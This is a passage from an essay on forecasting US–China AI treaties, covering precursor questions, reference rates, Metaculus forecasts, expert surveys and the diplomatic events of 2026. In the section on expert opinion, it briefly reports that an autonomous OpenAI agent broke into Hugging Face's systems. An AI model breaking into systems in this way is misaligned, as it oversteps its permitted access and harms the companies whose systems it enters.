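| Weapons destroyed under inspection | 2% | 90% | 13% | 0.04 bits |

The promise of a nuclear dialogue in the Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 is probably an example of a precursor that requires little commitment. A forecaster whose question tree included "the three leaders endorse a dialogue" would have recorded a success but learned very little about whether a treaty would follow.

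Dai and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem. They gave other models the answers to the precursor questions and measured how much those models' forecasts improved. Answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions cut the Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions had moved market prices nearly as much as Claude's, but their answers improved forecasts only modestly. The researchers read GPT-5.4's questions and found that many were about announcements or statements of intent rather than concrete actions. This is an impression from one model's questions, but it fits Fearon's argument that statements a government can make without consequence reveal little about what it would accept.

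Actions that a reluctant government would avoid are better evidence, but they are rare, so a tree made up only of them will usually give forecasters little information. They can also come too late to be informative. One of the Polymarket questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025. The arrest of two suspects moved the price by 0.135 bits, but formal charges four days later moved it by only 0.002 bits. Similarly, a question about a signing ceremony may resolve after everyone knows that the governments have agreed. The most useful treaty precursors are probably actions of this kind that come at an intermediate stage, such as letting foreign inspectors visit a site or giving negotiators permission to discuss specific limits.

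## Do ten-year forecasts of AI treaties carry information?

People have published probabilities that the United States and China will join an AI treaty in the 2030s. These forecasts carry information if we can expect them to score better than a simple reference rate, such as the same small chance every year. That rate is hard to choose, and the choice matters. A 2% yearly chance gives 18% over ten years, and 5% gives 40%.

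A forecast of 25% has a better expected Brier score than the 18% reference only if the true probability is above 21.5%, and a better one than the 40% reference only if it is below 32.5%. Both references are easy to defend. The 18% reference assumes a rate of about 2% a year, and the 15% per decade that Laplace's rule gave for a first strategic arms treaty with China comes to just under that. Someone who thinks AI will frighten governments more than missiles do might prefer 5% a year, which gives the 40% reference.

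A forecaster who knew nothing about AI or China could also arrive at about 25%. Picking 3% a year, because it lies between 2% and 5%, gives 26% over ten years. So a single plausible forecast doesn't show that the forecaster did more than guess an annual rate. Stronger evidence would be that the same forecasters ranked different agreements sensibly, or changed their probabilities by a reasonable amount after relevant events.

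### Joining a treaty and signing one

The Metaculus question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* opened in March 2024 and covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, requires only that the two countries sign such a treaty. The table shows how the crowd's forecasts changed.

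| Date of forecast | What had to happen | Before 2030 | Before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Both are parties | 20% | 30% |
| January 2025 | Both have signed | 35% | 59% |
| July 2025 | Both are parties | 19% | 30% |
| August 2025 | Both are parties | 16% | 25% |
| August 2025 | Both have signed | 26% | 40% |

Signing should be more likely than joining, because a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The two August forecasts for 2035, 40% for signing and 25% for joining, imply a 63% chance that a treaty signed by then would also have both countries as parties. That seems reasonable, since four of the six US–Russian strategic arms treaties entered into force.

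It is harder to explain why the signing forecast fell from 59% to 40% in seven months. The passage of time accounts for only about two points. Nineteen people had answered in January, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows 26 in August, so a few newcomers may have caused much of the change. The question about joining had only 22 forecasters. With crowds this small, a drop of five or ten points may be due more to who took part than to the prospects for a treaty.

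The forecasters also seem to have had little idea when a treaty might be signed. In January 2025 they put the chance of signing at 35% before 2030, 59% before 2035 and 71% before 2040. These figures are close to the 35%, 58% and 73% that a constant 8.3% chance each year would give.

In spring 2026, a much larger group answered a vaguer question about the world in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses to a Council on Foreign Relations survey. On a scale where 100 meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules on AI, the median expectation was 29, and more than 80% of respondents answered below 50. The 29 is not the probability of a treaty, because governments could sign a narrow treaty and still disagree about most other rules. Respondents thought a deal between the United States and China was the most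 likely route to a binding agreement among many countries. They had little confidence in their answers. Of those who gave a location, 84% were based in North America.

### What one outcome can prove

If one forecaster gives an AI treaty a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 30%, the outcome will do little to settle which of them was better. If there is no treaty by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 0.90/0.70, or 1.3 to 1, and a reader who started out undecided would be 56% confident in the first. If there is a treaty, the evidence favours the second by 3 to 1, and the same reader would be 75% confident in the second.

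Suppose one forecaster gives an AI treaty a 30% chance of being agreed within ten years and another gives it 10%. Even if 30% is exactly right, there is a 70% chance that no treaty comes and the forecaster who said 10% looks better. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right forecaster would take, on average, forecasts of about 20 independent proposed treaties if the true chance of each was 30%, and about 26 if it was 10%. Governments are unlikely to attempt that many separate AI treaties in a decade.

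Only the first deadline on the question about joining has passed. Forecasters gave the United States and China about a 1% chance of being parties to an AI treaty by 1 January 2025. They weren't, and the crowd received a baseline score of 98.2 out of a possible 100. That outcome was only 1.04 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under a 5% forecast, so the high score is almost no evidence of how good the forecasts for 2035 are.

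The platform also has to stay open until the question resolves, which is 2040 for the last deadline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed, ran long enough for one-year questions about American and Chinese AI, such as *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020), but it closed before a ten-year question opened at the same time would have reached its deadline.

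### What the forecasts may get right

Long-range forecasts could be useful even if their probabilities are wrong, provided they rank outcomes correctly by likelihood. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new international AI safety organisation before 2029, and a 16% chance that the United States and China would be parties to an AI treaty by 2030. In June 2026, they gave a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The forecasts were lower for agreements that would require governments to give up more, but most people could have guessed that order without the forecasts.

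The order is less convincing when the numbers come from different platforms. In March 2026, nine traders on Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AI development* put the chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23%. The question required a halt to training or deploying the most advanced systems, with serious enforcement. Metaculus gave almost the same chance, 25%, for joining any treaty that merely monitored AI development. The 23% looks much too high beside the 25%, although the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because the moratorium could be a coordinated policy without a treaty.

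The Metaculus forecasts also give a rough range for 2035, from 25% to 59% depending on the date and wording. All of them conflict with plans that assume a treaty is certain to come or certain not to. But 22 people agreeing that a treaty is neither certain nor impossible adds little information.

I think the strongest argument for long-range forecasts is that people can state what their number depends on.

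*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The experts gave even odds that such a disaster, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that year.

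A forecaster could build on this by giving a treaty, say, a 40% chance by 2036 if there is such a disaster and 15% if there isn't. The overall forecast is then 23%. Someone who disagrees can say whether they think a disaster is less likely or expect a weaker reaction from governments. More than 70% of the respondents in Brandt and Segal's survey thought a serious AI accident would make international rules more coherent, so they would at least agree that the first figure should be higher than the second.

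Stating a forecast's conditions also stops readers from misunderstanding the number. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, a report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, gives at least a 40% chance that there will be enough time to put an AI safety agreement in place while it can still reduce extinction risk. Governments may not use that time, so the chance of an agreement could be far below 40%.

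### Why there is so little to go on

The lack of a close reference class is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. If we count only three years in which governments could have agreed on a treaty about advanced AI, Laplace's rule gives 71% for the next ten. If we count ten years, it gives 48%. The rule assigns high probabilities to new subjects simply because few years have passed without a treaty.

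A treaty would also depend on a few leaders, most of whom we can't name yet. In November 2026, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so even if a forecaster believed him, his assurance would cover only about two of the next ten years.

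Nobody knows how capable AI will be in ten years. In June 2026, the range on Metaculus for the arrival of "weakly general AI" ran from November 2026 to March 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. Rapid progress might frighten governments into a treaty, or convince each of them that it's too risky to stop developing AI. A ten-year treaty forecast has to average over these possibilities.

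Expert opinion can also go out of date quickly. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that closed on 15 July 2026, just before the news that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The forecast also depends on which agreements the question's wording covers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI, and acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. An agreement to share the results of safety tests would require far less of governments, but it might also count as a treaty that "monitors AI development". If a forecaster gives the first a 2% chance and the second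 25%, nearly all of the forecast probability of a treaty comes from the weaker agreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey had a similar problem. Its median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

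*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that policymakers shouldn't rely on probabilities that come from no validated method. The essay is about human extinction and explicitly doesn't reject forecasting in general, so it would be unfair to cite it against every treaty forecast. Treaties have some precedents, and people can check whether one was signed by a given date. Waiting for a deadline is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction, as Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)*. But the first essay also says that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and a 25% forecast from 22 people, given without reasons, would not meet that requirement either.

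### The autumn of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that officials had held the first session during trade talks. It was therefore not much of a surprise when the leaders agreed the next day to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

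The 9% forecast for limits on frontier AI is more interesting because it was made in June, after the leaders had agreed to talk. Forecasters evidently didn't expect talks to lead to limits soon. Specialists were still arguing over whether limits should be a goal. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the former American official Chris McGuire wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's.

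On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. It was not an agreement between states, so it couldn't resolve any of the treaty questions. Its effect on the chance of a treaty is unclear. Companies used to outside auditors might accept international inspections more readily, but governments might decide that voluntary rules were enough. In the June survey, forecasters who expected governments to be slow to restrict AI releases had argued that industry restraint would replace state action.

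The dialogue had produced little that was binding by late November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On 16 November the US tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions and changing US politics would test the improved relations.

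Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said at one point that this covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered major operations. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. A forecasting question about such an agreement could have been very hard to resolve.

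The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that the two countries agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The later understanding goes further, but it concerns how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit what companies may build, so it gives no reason to think the 9% was too low.

The published treaty forecasts on Metaculus predate September 2026, so they don't show whether forecasters changed their minds after that autumn's events. We can still estimate roughly how much the forecasts should have moved. If the chance of a treaty was the same every day, the 25% forecast from August 2025 should have fallen to 22% by December 2026 because less time remained. Suppose governments heading for a treaty would have launched an AI dialogue 90% of the time, and other governments 70% of the time, since talks require little of them. The dialogue then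 raises the 22% to 27%. A forecaster who said 25% in both months could therefore have taken all the news into account. Most of the increase should have come in May, when the leaders agreed to talk, and very little in September.

### What to do with a number like 25%

A government can use a very uncertain forecast if its decision would be the same across the whole plausible range. For example, a ministry might be able to spend $1 million now on training inspectors and save $10 million if a treaty came. The training is worthwhile if the chance of a treaty is above 10%. All of the Metaculus forecasts for 2035 and the 18% reference are above that, so the ministry doesn't need to know which is right. If the training cost $3 million, the chance would have to be above 30%. The August 2025 forecasts for joining and signing fall on either side of 30%, and neither is reliable enough to base the decision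 on.

It is also reasonable to use the forecasts to compare agreements, or to ask the same people the same question again after an important event. AI systems may make repeated questioning much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They could answer a treaty question every week, and the results would not shift because a few newcomers had joined the crowd. However, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, where experts thought they still trailed the best superforecasters. AI systems' ten-year forecasts are too recent for anyone to have checked them.

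The forecasts are too imprecise for a fall from 30% to 25% among 22 people to be evidence that diplomacy is failing. Multiplying the 25% into an estimate of AI risk would make that estimate look more precise than it is. A low probability also doesn't show that governments shouldn't try for a treaty. The forecast already includes a guess about how hard they will try, but not an estimate of how much the chance would rise if they tried harder.
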